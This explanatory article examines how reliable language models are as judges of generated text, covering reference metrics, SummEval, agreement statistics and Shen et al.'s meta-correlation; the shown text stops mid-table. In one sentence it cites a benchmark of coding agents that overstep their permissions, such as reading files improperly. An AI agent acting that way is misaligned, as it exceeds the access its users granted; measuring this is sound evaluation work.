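# How Reliable Are Language Models as Judges of Generated Text?

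## What is an LLM judge, and what would make its scores trustworthy?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a text or choose the better of two. The text is usually another model's output, such as a news summary, an answer to a user's question or an essay. Developers use judges because human readers are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics work poorly on writing that has no single correct form. A judge will return a score for almost anything, so developers need separate evidence that its scores reflect the quality of the text.

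### Why generated text is hard to score

A program can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing each answer with a key, but there is no such key for a summary. In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out that there is no practical limit to the number of equally good summaries in abstractive summarization, where a system writes its own sentences instead of copying them from the article. Older metrics get around this by comparing the text with a reference, a version written by a person.

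The best-known of them, *BLEU*, comes from machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed it in 2002, noting that human evaluations could take months while developers needed to check the effect of daily changes. BLEU counts how many of a translation's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in professional translations of the same sentence. It caps the credit for repetition, so a candidate consisting of "the" seven times scores 2/7 on single words, rather than 7/7, against the reference "The cat is on the mat". The final score is the geometric mean of the four proportions, times a penalty of e^(1 − r/c) when the candidate text (length c) is shorter than the references (length r). One human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two, so the score depends heavily on the references available. Papineni and colleagues claimed a match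 with human opinion only for averages over many sentences, and warned that scores on single sentences would often differ from it.

*ROUGE* (2004) applied the idea to summaries by counting the words and word sequences that a machine summary shares with human ones. These counts can miss differences in meaning. In an example from Lin (2004), the reference is "police killed the gunman", and the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same score for shared word sequences.

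Later metrics replaced exact matching with neural networks. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector that depends on its context. It matches each piece of the reference to the most similar piece of the candidate and averages the similarities to get recall. Matching each piece of the candidate to the reference in the same way gives precision, and the final score combines the two. This helps with paraphrase. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", an error that BERTScore is meant to avoid.

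Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, use a probability instead. BART is a model that turns one text into another, and the metric adds up the logarithm of the probability it assigns to each successive word of the summary, given the article and the words so far:

BARTScore = Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the article and y is the summary. In this form the metric needs no reference, though users can also replace either text with one. But probability is a rough proxy for quality. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared BARTScore with human judgments of consistency, meaning how well a summary agrees factually with its source. The correlation was 0.74 on one set of summaries that stay close to the article's wording and 0.18 on another set that rewords it more freely.

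References also may not be very good. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), experts rated news summaries from 1 to 5. The human-written references averaged 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, while summaries by BART averaged 4.18 and 4.25. Many of the references were bullet points run together, and some contained links and teasers for other stories. A metric that rewards similarity to such a reference can penalize a better summary.

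### How a judge turns a text into a number

A language model that follows instructions can judge text without a reference, using criteria the user states in ordinary words. Three papers from the spring of 2023 established the practice. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) gave models the same instructions and questions that human raters receive. Three English teachers and four models rated 400 short stories, half written by people and half by GPT-2, an early language model. The teachers and the two strongest models rated the human stories higher, while the two weaker models showed no clear preference. Liu and colleagues had posted the first version of G-Eval on 29 March, some weeks before Chiang and Lee called their own proposal the first of its kind. In June, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues,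 2023) extended the method to chatbots, using 80 two-turn questions and comparing the results with thousands of human votes.

A program pastes the material into a fixed prompt, sends it to the model and extracts the verdict from the reply. For example, one news story in SummEval is about a guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace while a tourist, David Meadwell, filmed him. The first of two summaries describes this clearly. The second opens with Meadwell filming and continues "he lost his footing", so the tourist seems to have fallen. It then describes the incident as "caught on a manhole cover". The table shows three ways to have a judge evaluate these summaries. The prompts are shortened versions of those Shen and colleagues wrote for relevance, and the replies are invented.

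| Format | Material | Instruction | Possible reply | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Article, second summary | Score relevance from one to five; give a one-sentence reason, then the score | "It covers the fall but muddles who fell. 3" | 3 |
| Pointwise, with a description of each level | Article, second summary | Choose A to E, where C means that some of the content is relevant and some is not, and D that most of it is | "D" | 4 |
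| Pairwise | Article, both summaries | Choose A if the first is more relevant, B if the second is, C if they are equal | "A" | A win for the first summary |

All three prompts also define relevance as the selection of important content from the article. These written criteria are the judge's rubric, which is more detailed when it describes every level. The prompts of Zheng and colleagues are looser, with one overall verdict covering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model first explains its verdict, then gives it in double square brackets so that a program can find it. For questions with a known solution, the prompt can also include a reference answer.

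Pairwise judging spares the model from having to apply a fixed scale consistently, but it requires many more calls. Sixteen systems make 120 pairs, so 100 articles require 12,000 comparisons, or 24,000 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to guard against position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Pointwise judging needs only 1,600 calls, but each judge uses the scale differently. In Chiang and Lee's study, teachers rated the likability of 200 human-written stories at 3.78 on average, while one OpenAI model gave the same stories 3.99 and ChatGPT gave them 2.44, although all of them rated these stories above GPT-2's. A score of 3 therefore means little unless we know which judge gave it, and changing the judge model partway through a project can shift every score.

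Reading off a pointwise score also involves a choice. The usual way is to take the number that the model writes. Liu and colleagues found two faults with this: one digit, often 3, tends to dominate, and models return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so that many texts tie. Their method, G-Eval, first has the model write its own evaluation steps from the criteria, then has it fill in a form with a score. In place of the single digit it uses the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each:

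score = Σ p(s) × s

Suppose a judge's most likely score for each of two summaries is 3, with probability 0.6. For the first summary, the remaining probability is 0.3 on 4 and 0.1 on 2, so the probability-weighted average is 3.2. For the second, it is 0.1 on 4 and 0.3 on 2, so the average is 2.8. Averaging therefore separates two summaries that would tie on their most likely score. This method uses the probabilities of the possible ratings, unlike BARTScore, which uses the probabilities of the words in the summary.

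GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 scores for each text and used their frequencies. Weighting modestly raised the average rank correlation with human ratings on SummEval, from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4 and from 0.346 to 0.401 for the weaker GPT-3.5. In their worked example, a summary scores 2.59 for coherence. The article describes a row between the pundit Paul Merson and the footballer Andros Townsend, whom Tottenham had brought on with seven minutes left, but the summary says Merson came on. That is an error of consistency, and the decimal score does not show whether it lowered the rating for coherence, which is supposed to be measured separately.

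By 2026 judges had become a routine part of AI benchmarks. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, tested them on four kinds of material: school students' argumentative essays, responses to requests that threaten national security or public safety, other potentially harmful content, and transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. None of the judges was reliable on all four, although the samples were small, at ten to sixteen items per benchmark, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Judges are also used in training, for what *FairJudge* (2026) calls "preference-based alignment", in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that people or judges prefer. A judge's errors can therefore end up in the model itself, as well as misinforming people who read benchmark results.

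### Reliability and validity

A measurement can be unreliable or invalid. A judge is reliable if it gives the same result when it judges the same thing again, and its results are valid if they measure the quality they are supposed to measure. Both ideas come from measurement theory, which *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applied to metrics for generated text.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. A pairwise judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time it is run on the same pair, but if the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, the judge is right half of the time, no better than a coin flip. Swapping the two answers reveals this fault, because the judge then picks the other text. A judge that always picks the longer answer would pass both the repetition test and the swapping test, even though it measures only length. No amount of checking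 that judge against itself would reveal the fault. When Zheng and colleagues found that examples in the prompt made GPT-4's verdicts more consistent, they cautioned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

Real judges can score very consistently and still agree poorly with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave the identical score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, respectively, but their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340. Disagreement among the raters cannot explain these low correlations, because any two raters correlated at 0.967 on average. The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence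 of how a strong judge would do on strong answers.

Reliability still matters because a judge whose scores vary widely between runs cannot track quality closely on any one run. Averaging repeated scores, as G-Eval does with its 20 samples, reduces this random variation, but it does not remove a consistent preference for length. A judge is faithful if its scores track the quality named in its prompt. Testing this requires comparing the scores with an external standard, which in practice has nearly always been human ratings.

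### SummEval, the usual yardstick

For summaries, much of that testing has used SummEval. Fabbri and colleagues took 100 articles at random from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories and gathered the summaries that 16 systems had produced for each. (*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* counts 17 systems and 1,700 summaries.) Three experts, all of whom had written about summarization, and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5, which makes 12,800 sets of ratings on four criteria:

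- **Coherence:** whether the sentences build into an organized whole.
- **Consistency:** whether the source supports every statement.
- **Fluency:** the quality of the individual sentences.
- **Relevance:** whether the summary selects the important content and leaves out the rest.

The two groups of raters scored the same summaries differently. For the clear summary of the guard's fall, the experts gave 5.0 on all four criteria and the crowd gave between 3.4 and 3.8. For the muddled one, the experts' consistency score dropped to 2.0, while the crowd's stayed at 3.4. A third summary of the story was accurate but contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd gave it 2.8 and 3.2. Across the whole set, the correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero.

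Human raters have the same problem of reliability and validity. The crowd workers' agreement with one another was 0.49 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement, slightly higher than the experts' 0.41 in their first round. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the workers let a general impression influence all four scores. The experts reached 0.71 only after a second round in which they revisited their large disagreements and could see each other's scores, so the higher figure partly reflects discussion. Later studies of LLM judges generally use the experts' average as the standard, which is reasonable, although it reflects the views of three people.

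Consistency scores in the set also cluster near the top of the five-point scale. Twelve of the 17 rows of system scores that Fabbri and colleagues print average 4.8 or more for consistency, whereas coherence averages range from 2.28 to 4.18. A judge therefore has substantial differences to detect in coherence, but only very small ones among most systems in consistency. The systems also date from 2017 to 2019, before the chat models whose writing judges now mostly grade.

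## How is a judge's agreement with people measured, and how high is it?

Researchers usually test a judge on texts that people have already rated, and count how often the judge agrees with those ratings. The result depends on the statistic, on whether it describes single texts or whole systems, and on whose ratings serve as the standard. One study reports figures from 0.51 to 0.96 for the same strong judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

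### Statistics for labels and scores

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a person choose the same label. Two raters who guess will also agree some of the time, and Cohen's kappa subtracts that part:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose people call 90 of 100 answers good, and a judge also calls 90 good but picks them at random. Both will say "good" on about 81 answers and "bad" on about one, so raw agreement is 82% and kappa is zero. If both raters used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 82% would give a kappa of 0.64.

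Kappa is hard to interpret when one label is very rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, includes violations that almost never occur. Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on improper file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two of the rare violations, even though raw agreement was high. With so few positive cases, a few disagreements push kappa to about zero. Such a value mostly means that the sample is inadequate for telling whether the judge detects the violation.

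Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with several raters and ordered scales. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, it can count a gap of three points as worse than a gap of one. For two raters and unordered labels, it gives nearly the same value as kappa.

For numerical scores, researchers mostly report correlations. Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of item pairs that the two raters order the same way, minus the share they order differently. None of the three changes when a judge's scores are all shifted by the same amount. If people give three essays 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 1, 2 and 3, all three correlations are 1, although the judge scores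 every essay one point lower than people do. Such a shift matters when the score has to reach a threshold, such as a pass mark. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore also reports the average size of the error in grade points and a kappa for the decision to pass or fail.

### Single texts and whole systems

A developer may want to know whether one answer is good, or which of several models writes the best answers on average. A judge can do well on either task and badly on the other.

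Averaging over many comparisons cancels only a judge's random errors, as it does with repeated scores from one judge, so the judge that agrees with people more often may still rank systems less accurately. If people prefer system A to system B in 60% of comparisons, a judge that gets 30% of all comparisons wrong at random will still prefer A in 54% of them (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). Over a thousand comparisons, it will nearly always rank A first. If people instead prefer A in 550 of 1,000 comparisons, and a second judge errs in only 100, each time in favour of B, that judge agrees with people 90% of the time but prefers A in only 450 comparisons, so it wrongly ranks B first.

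A judge may agree with people more closely on overall rankings than on individual scores, or the other way round. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three experimental settings on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. All three judges ranked the settings in the same order as the three human annotators, but the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the human scores. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of search engines, found the opposite pattern. Its judges agreed with people on the relevance of individual results about as well as earlier work had found. But human judgments placed some artificial reference rankings above every LLM-based ranker, and the judges reversed that order.

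*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters, using five judges, nine systems and 4,000 comparisons with human votes. Kendall's τ between the judge's ranking and the human one was 0.889 for two judges, 0.667 for two more and 0.167 for the fifth. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so these values correspond to 2, 6 and 15 pairs in the wrong order. The two low-cost judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, agreed with the human ranking more closely than two larger models from Anthropic. However, nine systems is a small sample, and purely random errors could have produced any of these values.

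Researchers can calculate a judge's correlation with people by correlating the average scores of systems, by correlating the scores within each article and averaging the results, or by pooling all the scores. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) compared twelve combinations of correlation coefficient and grouping method on 30 datasets. By one of its criteria, Pearson's r on system averages ranked first on some datasets and last on another. A correlation is therefore hard to compare with others if the report doesn't say how the scores were grouped.

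### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest comparison so far, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. It collected about 541,000 judgments, including repeated runs and runs with the answers swapped. It set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and suppressed the models' built-in reasoning where possible, so the results may understate what some of these judges can do.

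Norman and colleagues used three benchmarks that differ in what counts as a correct verdict. MT-Bench, the chatbot test by Zheng and colleagues, covers eight categories from writing to mathematics. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models and voted for one answer or a tie. Norman and colleagues used 2,391 of these comparisons. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. JudgeBench has 350 items on which one answer is objectively correct.

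RewardBench's standard loading program always puts the chosen response first, so the human label is always "A". Chance agreement then equals raw agreement, because both are the share of verdicts in which the judge picks "A", and kappa is exactly zero for every judge. Norman and colleagues had predicted values no higher than 0.05 on this benchmark. After they randomized the order to fix this problem, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

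| Judge | MT-Bench raw | MT-Bench kappa (rank) | RewardBench raw | RewardBench kappa (rank) | JudgeBench rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 (1) | 0.956 | 0.898 (1) | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 (2) | 0.943 | 0.879 (4) | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.845 | 0.486 (3) | 0.921 | 0.826 (12) | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 (5) | 0.892 | 0.769 (17) | 20 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.828 | 0.430 (17) | 0.920 | 0.834 (10) | 5 |
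| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.788 | 0.376 (21) | 0.901 | 0.798 (15) | 16 |

On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. This gap is too large to come from chance agreement among three balanced labels (A, B and tie), which is how Norman and colleagues explain what they call "kappa deflation". Guessing among three such labels would succeed about a third of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that chance rate would turn a raw agreement of 0.849 into a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 0.77, and two balanced labels would give 0.70. Its actual kappa is 0.511. Chance correction alone would produce that value only if chance agreement were 0.69, which would require both raters to favor the same label, each choosing it about four times out of five.

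The more likely cause is that the two figures cover different items. Norman and colleagues calculate raw agreement only on items where the human label is not a tie. They mention no such restriction for kappa, and they list MT-Bench's labels as A, B and tie. If a person votes for a tie and the judge picks a winner, the disagreement lowers kappa but doesn't affect raw agreement. With a chance rate of one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to 67% agreement on all items, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023 with ties included. RewardBench has no human ties, so we can use it to check this explanation. Its raw agreement of 0.956 predicts a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.898.

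Chance accounts for perhaps 15 points of Gemini's 34-point gap on MT-Bench, and the rest comes from close comparisons that people rated as ties. Norman and colleagues are right that "85% agreement" on this benchmark is less impressive than it sounds. A developer who wants to know how a judge handles near-equal answers would need to look at the tied items separately, since neither figure shows this.

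The rankings also change a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B is fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 goes from seventeenth to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the top three on every benchmark. The rankings change partly because the scores are close. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges fall within 13.5 points of kappa, with an average of 0.7 points between neighbours, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places. The benchmarks also test different skills, since choosing the answer people prefer is different from finding the correct one.

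### How often people agree with one another

Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa of 0.511 is roughly what one person would score against another. On the first turn of MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that two people agreed on 63% of comparisons with ties included and 81% without them, while GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% and 85%. On the second turn, with ties included, the figures were 67% for two people and 66% for GPT-4. If chance agreement is one third, the human figures with ties included translate into kappas of about 0.45 and 0.5. The two studies did not use exactly the same comparisons, so these kappas are only roughly comparable with Gemini's.

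People were also willing to reconsider some of their votes. When a labeller's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the labeller GPT-4's judgment. The labellers called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Agreement between GPT-4 and people on non-tied votes rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% as the difference in the models' win rates grew.

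A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, a rate often called the ceiling, without having better taste than they do. Suppose each person picks the majority's answer 90% of the time and slips at random otherwise. Two people then agree on 82% of items (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a random person on 90%. GPT-4's lead over the human labellers could come entirely from fewer random slips.

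Pooling the human labels can make the comparison even less fair, because a majority vote or average smooths out individual mistakes and is easier to match than one person's rating. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) instead compared the judge and a held-out human rater on the same items, grouped by how much the human raters agreed. On three software engineering benchmarks, which included code summaries and descriptions of code changes, the best judges from the original studies scored below the human baseline overall. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on those judges.

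A judge's measured agreement with people can depend more on which people are chosen than on which judge is. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found that one judge's scores on SummEval correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' scores and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. A judge model 64 times larger did not close the gap. The crowd's average was statistically reliable, so it was not just noise, but the experts predicted it no better than the judge did.

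### Texts with more than one defensible rating

Even careful raters can disagree. A comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another, and a single rater may see both readings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when such a rater can give only one answer.

When raters must choose one label, their answers don't show whether they would also have accepted the other. Suppose 40% of raters mark a comment "toxic" and 60% "not toxic". If half of the 60% would have accepted either label, then 70% of raters consider "toxic" reasonable, but if none of them would have, the figure is 40%. A moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic needs to know which figure is right. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can recover the full set of acceptable answers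 from forced choices only if the task tells raters how to resolve such cases, for instance with a "maybe" option and instructions to use it whenever both labels fit.

This distorts the measurement of judges because a judge and a person who both think either label fits can still count as disagreeing, if one habitually answers "yes" and the other "no". When judges chose the negative label for fluency in SummEval, the chance that they would also have accepted the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the model. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by agreement on all acceptable answers. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxicity and Mistral Small seventh by forced-choice agreement, but Mistral Small ranked first by agreement on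 all acceptable answers.

These figures depend on assumptions about which other answers people would have accepted. The existing datasets held only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the wider sets of acceptable answers, varying how often a person who chose one label would also have accepted the other. The size of the loss in real use is therefore uncertain. In the experiments, about 100 items rated both ways, by forced choice and by marking every acceptable answer, were enough to correct most of the error.

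### Human ratings as a standard

Repeating a human evaluation can also give a different result. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) examined three published evaluations, each of which other teams had repeated twice. In every case, one repeat matched the original and the other contradicted it. Huidrom and Belz gave the same tasks to groups of three or four open models, and the models' judgements agreed with the original and the matching repeat each time. For the coherence of basketball reports, the models' scores correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 with those two evaluations and at about −0.6 with the third. The third had ranked a simple template system best, while all the others ranked it worst. Huidrom and Belz suspect that a sign was reversed in the analysis, but did not confirm it.

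The finding is useful, but the correlations are calculated from averages for only three, five or seven systems. For meeting summaries, one of the seven "systems" was the human-written summary, which scored far above the rest. The models correlate with the original evaluation at 0.89 to 0.97 when that summary is included, but at only 0.21 to 0.57 when it is left out, based on the averages that Huidrom and Belz print. The matching human repeat still correlates at 0.88 without it. The models all picked the same best system as the original evaluation. They were good enough to expose an evaluation that had probably gone wrong, but much worse at ranking the systems in between.

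*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) questions more generally whether correlation with human ratings shows that a judge is valid. Early studies of judges relied on convergent validity, the principle from measurement theory that a new measure is valid if it correlates with an established measure of the same thing. This holds only if the established measure is itself valid. Chehbouni and colleagues point to two decades of human evaluations with vague instructions and shifting definitions of the criteria, and conclude that a high correlation with such ratings does not show what the judge or the human raters measured.

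Three later studies compared their judges with the same human ratings of fluency from SummEval, but gave the judges a different task from the one the annotators had. SummEval's annotators saw five summaries at once and rated the fluency of each from 1 to 5. One study showed its judge a single summary, used a scale from 1 to 3, and gave a new definition of fluency that covered spelling and word choice. Another told its judge that one star meant "disfluency", a term that usually refers to speech disorders. The third gave no definition and asked its judge either to choose between two summaries or to give a score out of 10.

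This position paper gives reasons to doubt judges but no new estimate of how wrong they are. Its objection is much stronger for qualities such as coherence or safety, which human ratings only attempt to measure, than for predicting which chatbot answer users will prefer. In the second case, users' votes are what the judge is meant to predict, so agreement with them is direct evidence of how well it does.

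### Where judges match people

Judges do best on narrow questions with clear criteria. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, had experts and judges mark whether a response met each item in a detailed rubric. Over 101 tasks, two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589, while o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at 0.603 and 0.605. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 items that three people had each labelled. The people agreed with one another at 0.801, and 27 of the judges met the study's standard for human-level agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a literature review, found a median kappa of 0.78 between judges and experts across ten studies.

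Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, similarly concluded that some language models are a viable alternative to human reviewers for simple quality and security checks. They tested 37 models with five prompts on 534 items, asking yes-or-no questions such as whether an answer encourages harm or reveals personal information. To stay in the study, the larger models had to score above 0.9 on F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are truly bad with the share of bad items that the judge flags. GPT-4o and several open models with 32 billion parameters or more passed. However, a single annotator supplied all the labels, so it is unknown how often a second person would have agreed with them.

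A developer can't assume that these results hold for a new task, and so has to pay for new human labels. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) reduces the number needed. It draws 20 random subsets of the texts, measures how well the judge agrees with other models on each, and sends human raters the subset whose agreement is closest to that on the whole collection. Compared with picking texts at random, this lowered the error in estimates of the judge's agreement with people by 18.7% on average and cut the labels needed by about a third.

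## What did Shen et al. find when LLMs graded summaries?

In 2023 Shen and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 could replace the experts who had rated SummEval's summaries. Both models agreed with the experts more closely than ROUGE did and usually picked the better of two systems, but they did much worse when the systems were close in quality. Shen and colleagues also found that a judge's agreement with people fell as the systems improved, and warned that judges could mislead developers as summarizers get better. Part of that drop in agreement is statistical and would appear even if the judge's errors did not grow.

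### The 2023 experiment

The study used 1,200 summaries from the 12 abstractive systems in SummEval, with 100 articles per system. It compared the LLMs' scores with the average score of the three experts. The LLMs were fixed versions of OpenAI's models, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 (ChatGPT) and gpt-4-0314, with the temperature set to zero. Grading 100 summaries with ChatGPT took about two minutes and cost around $2, while a person needed about ten hours.

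Shen and colleagues gave ChatGPT the three prompt formats illustrated earlier with the story of the guard's fall: a reason followed by a score (reason-then-score), a choice among five described levels (multiple choice), and a head-to-head comparison. Comparing all the systems head to head, in both orders, would have taken 13,200 calls, so they made these comparisons only for the 11 pairs of systems closest in quality. They tested GPT-4 with reason-then-score only.

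The method greatly affected the scores. ChatGPT's average for fluency was 2.59 with reason-then-score and 3.66 with multiple choice, while the experts' average was 4.61. Correlations do not reflect this kind of shift, but it matters to anyone deciding whether a summary deserves a 4.

### Better than ROUGE, weaker on close pairs

The table gives each method's Spearman correlation with the experts over all 1,200 summaries. The last two columns show how often the method agreed with the experts on which of two systems was better, averaged over the four criteria. To compare two systems, Shen and colleagues gave a point to the system with the higher-scoring summary of each article, or half a point to each for a tie, and added up the points.

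| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | All 66 pairs | Closest 11 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.193 | 0.155 | 0.075 | 0.323 | 44.75 | 3.75 |
| BARTScore, fine-tuned | 0.455 | 0.413 | 0.368 | 0.414 | 51.5 | 7 |
| ChatGPT, reason-then-score | 0.388 | 0.423 | 0.285 | 0.448 | 58.5 | 7 |
| ChatGPT, multiple choice | 0.424 | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.384 | 57 | 6.75 |
| GPT-4, reason-then-score | 0.427 | 0.556 | 0.498 | 0.448 | 56 | 6.75 |

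ChatGPT beat ROUGE-1 on every criterion. It did not clearly beat the version of BARTScore whose underlying model had trained on news summaries from the same collection, an advantage that developers lack on most new tasks. GPT-4 improved on both for consistency and fluency, but it picked the better system slightly less often than ChatGPT. This is another case where closer agreement with human ratings of single texts did not mean closer agreement about which system was better.

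ChatGPT got 58.5 of the 66 pairs right (89%). It got 7 of the 11 closest pairs right, no better than the fine-tuned BARTScore. On the other 55, it got 51.5 right (94%). Head-to-head comparison did not help on the closest pairs, where it got 6.5 of the 11 right. Guessing would get 3.67 of the 11 right, because a tie counts as a third possible outcome.

Even a very good judge might miss some of these close pairs, because the experts barely separated them. BART and Pegasus, the two best systems, split the experts' points for fluency 49.5 to 50.5. Across the 11 pairs and four criteria, the experts' split was no wider than 55 to 45 in 28 of 44 comparisons. A different set of 100 articles could have reversed many of those results. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, estimated this instability by redrawing the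 articles at random. Two human rankings of the same systems then correlated at a Kendall's τ of at most about 0.8 to 0.85, on SummEval and on a similar dataset. Some of ChatGPT's four misses may therefore come from noise in the experts' scores.

Older metrics had the same problem. Deutsch and colleagues found that the typical reported gain of a new summarizer over earlier work was about half a ROUGE-1 point. For systems that close, ROUGE rankings had almost no correlation with human rankings. Developers mostly need to compare a new version with a slightly older one, so 7 out of 11 is a better measure of a judge's value to them than 58.5 out of 66.

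### Agreement differs from system to system

Shen and colleagues then calculated the correlation separately for each system's 100 summaries. For consistency, ChatGPT's correlation with the experts ranged from −0.09 on the summaries by T5 to 0.53 on those by GPT-2. The correlation across all 1,200 summaries was 0.42, higher than for 11 of the 12 systems. Pooling the summaries adds the large, obvious differences between systems, so much of ChatGPT's overall agreement came from recognizing the weak systems. For a later open judge with 32 billion parameters, Narayanan found that which system wrote a summary accounted for 45% of the variance in the judge's consistency scores, compared with 34% for the experts' scores.

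Judges also scored some systems consistently too high or too low. The experts gave GPT-2 an average of 3.63 for coherence, the fourth highest of the 12 systems, and gave a system called Fast-abs-rl 2.38, the second lowest. GPT-4 reversed their order, giving 2.99 to GPT-2 and 4.41 to Fast-abs-rl. GPT-2's summaries contained many factual errors, which may have lowered GPT-4's coherence scores for them. Scoring more articles would not correct this kind of bias. The reversal is good evidence for Shen and colleagues' claim that a judge may unfairly favour some systems, and it doesn't depend on correlations within a system.

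### The meta-correlation

To find out whether agreement depends on quality, Shen and colleagues introduced the meta-correlation. The calculation has three steps. For each system i, the average human score over its N summaries (here 100) gives the system's quality:

Qᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ human score of summary j

The correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores, over those same summaries, gives the judge's performance on that system:

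Pᵢ = ρ(judge's scores for system i, human scores for system i)

The meta-correlation is then the correlation between the two lists:

M = ρ([Q₁ … Qₖ], [P₁ … Pₖ])

There are 12 systems, so k is 12. If agreement is unrelated to quality, M should be near zero. A negative M means the judge agrees with people less on better systems. The table shows the values used to calculate M for seven of the systems.

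| System | Relevance: experts' average (Q) | Relevance: GPT-4's agreement (P) | Consistency: experts' average (Q) | Consistency: ChatGPT's agreement (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve-abs | 3.15 | 0.500 | 3.27 | 0.404 |
| GPT-2 | 3.30 | 0.479 | 3.40 | 0.528 |
| Pointer Generator | 3.55 | 0.425 | 4.65 | 0.229 |
| ROUGESal | 3.83 | 0.237 | 4.82 | 0.178 |
| T5 | 4.23 | 0.210 | 4.93 | −0.086 |
| BART | 4.25 | 0.143 | 4.94 | −0.072 |
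| Pegasus | 4.26 | 0.005 | 4.91 | 0.003 |

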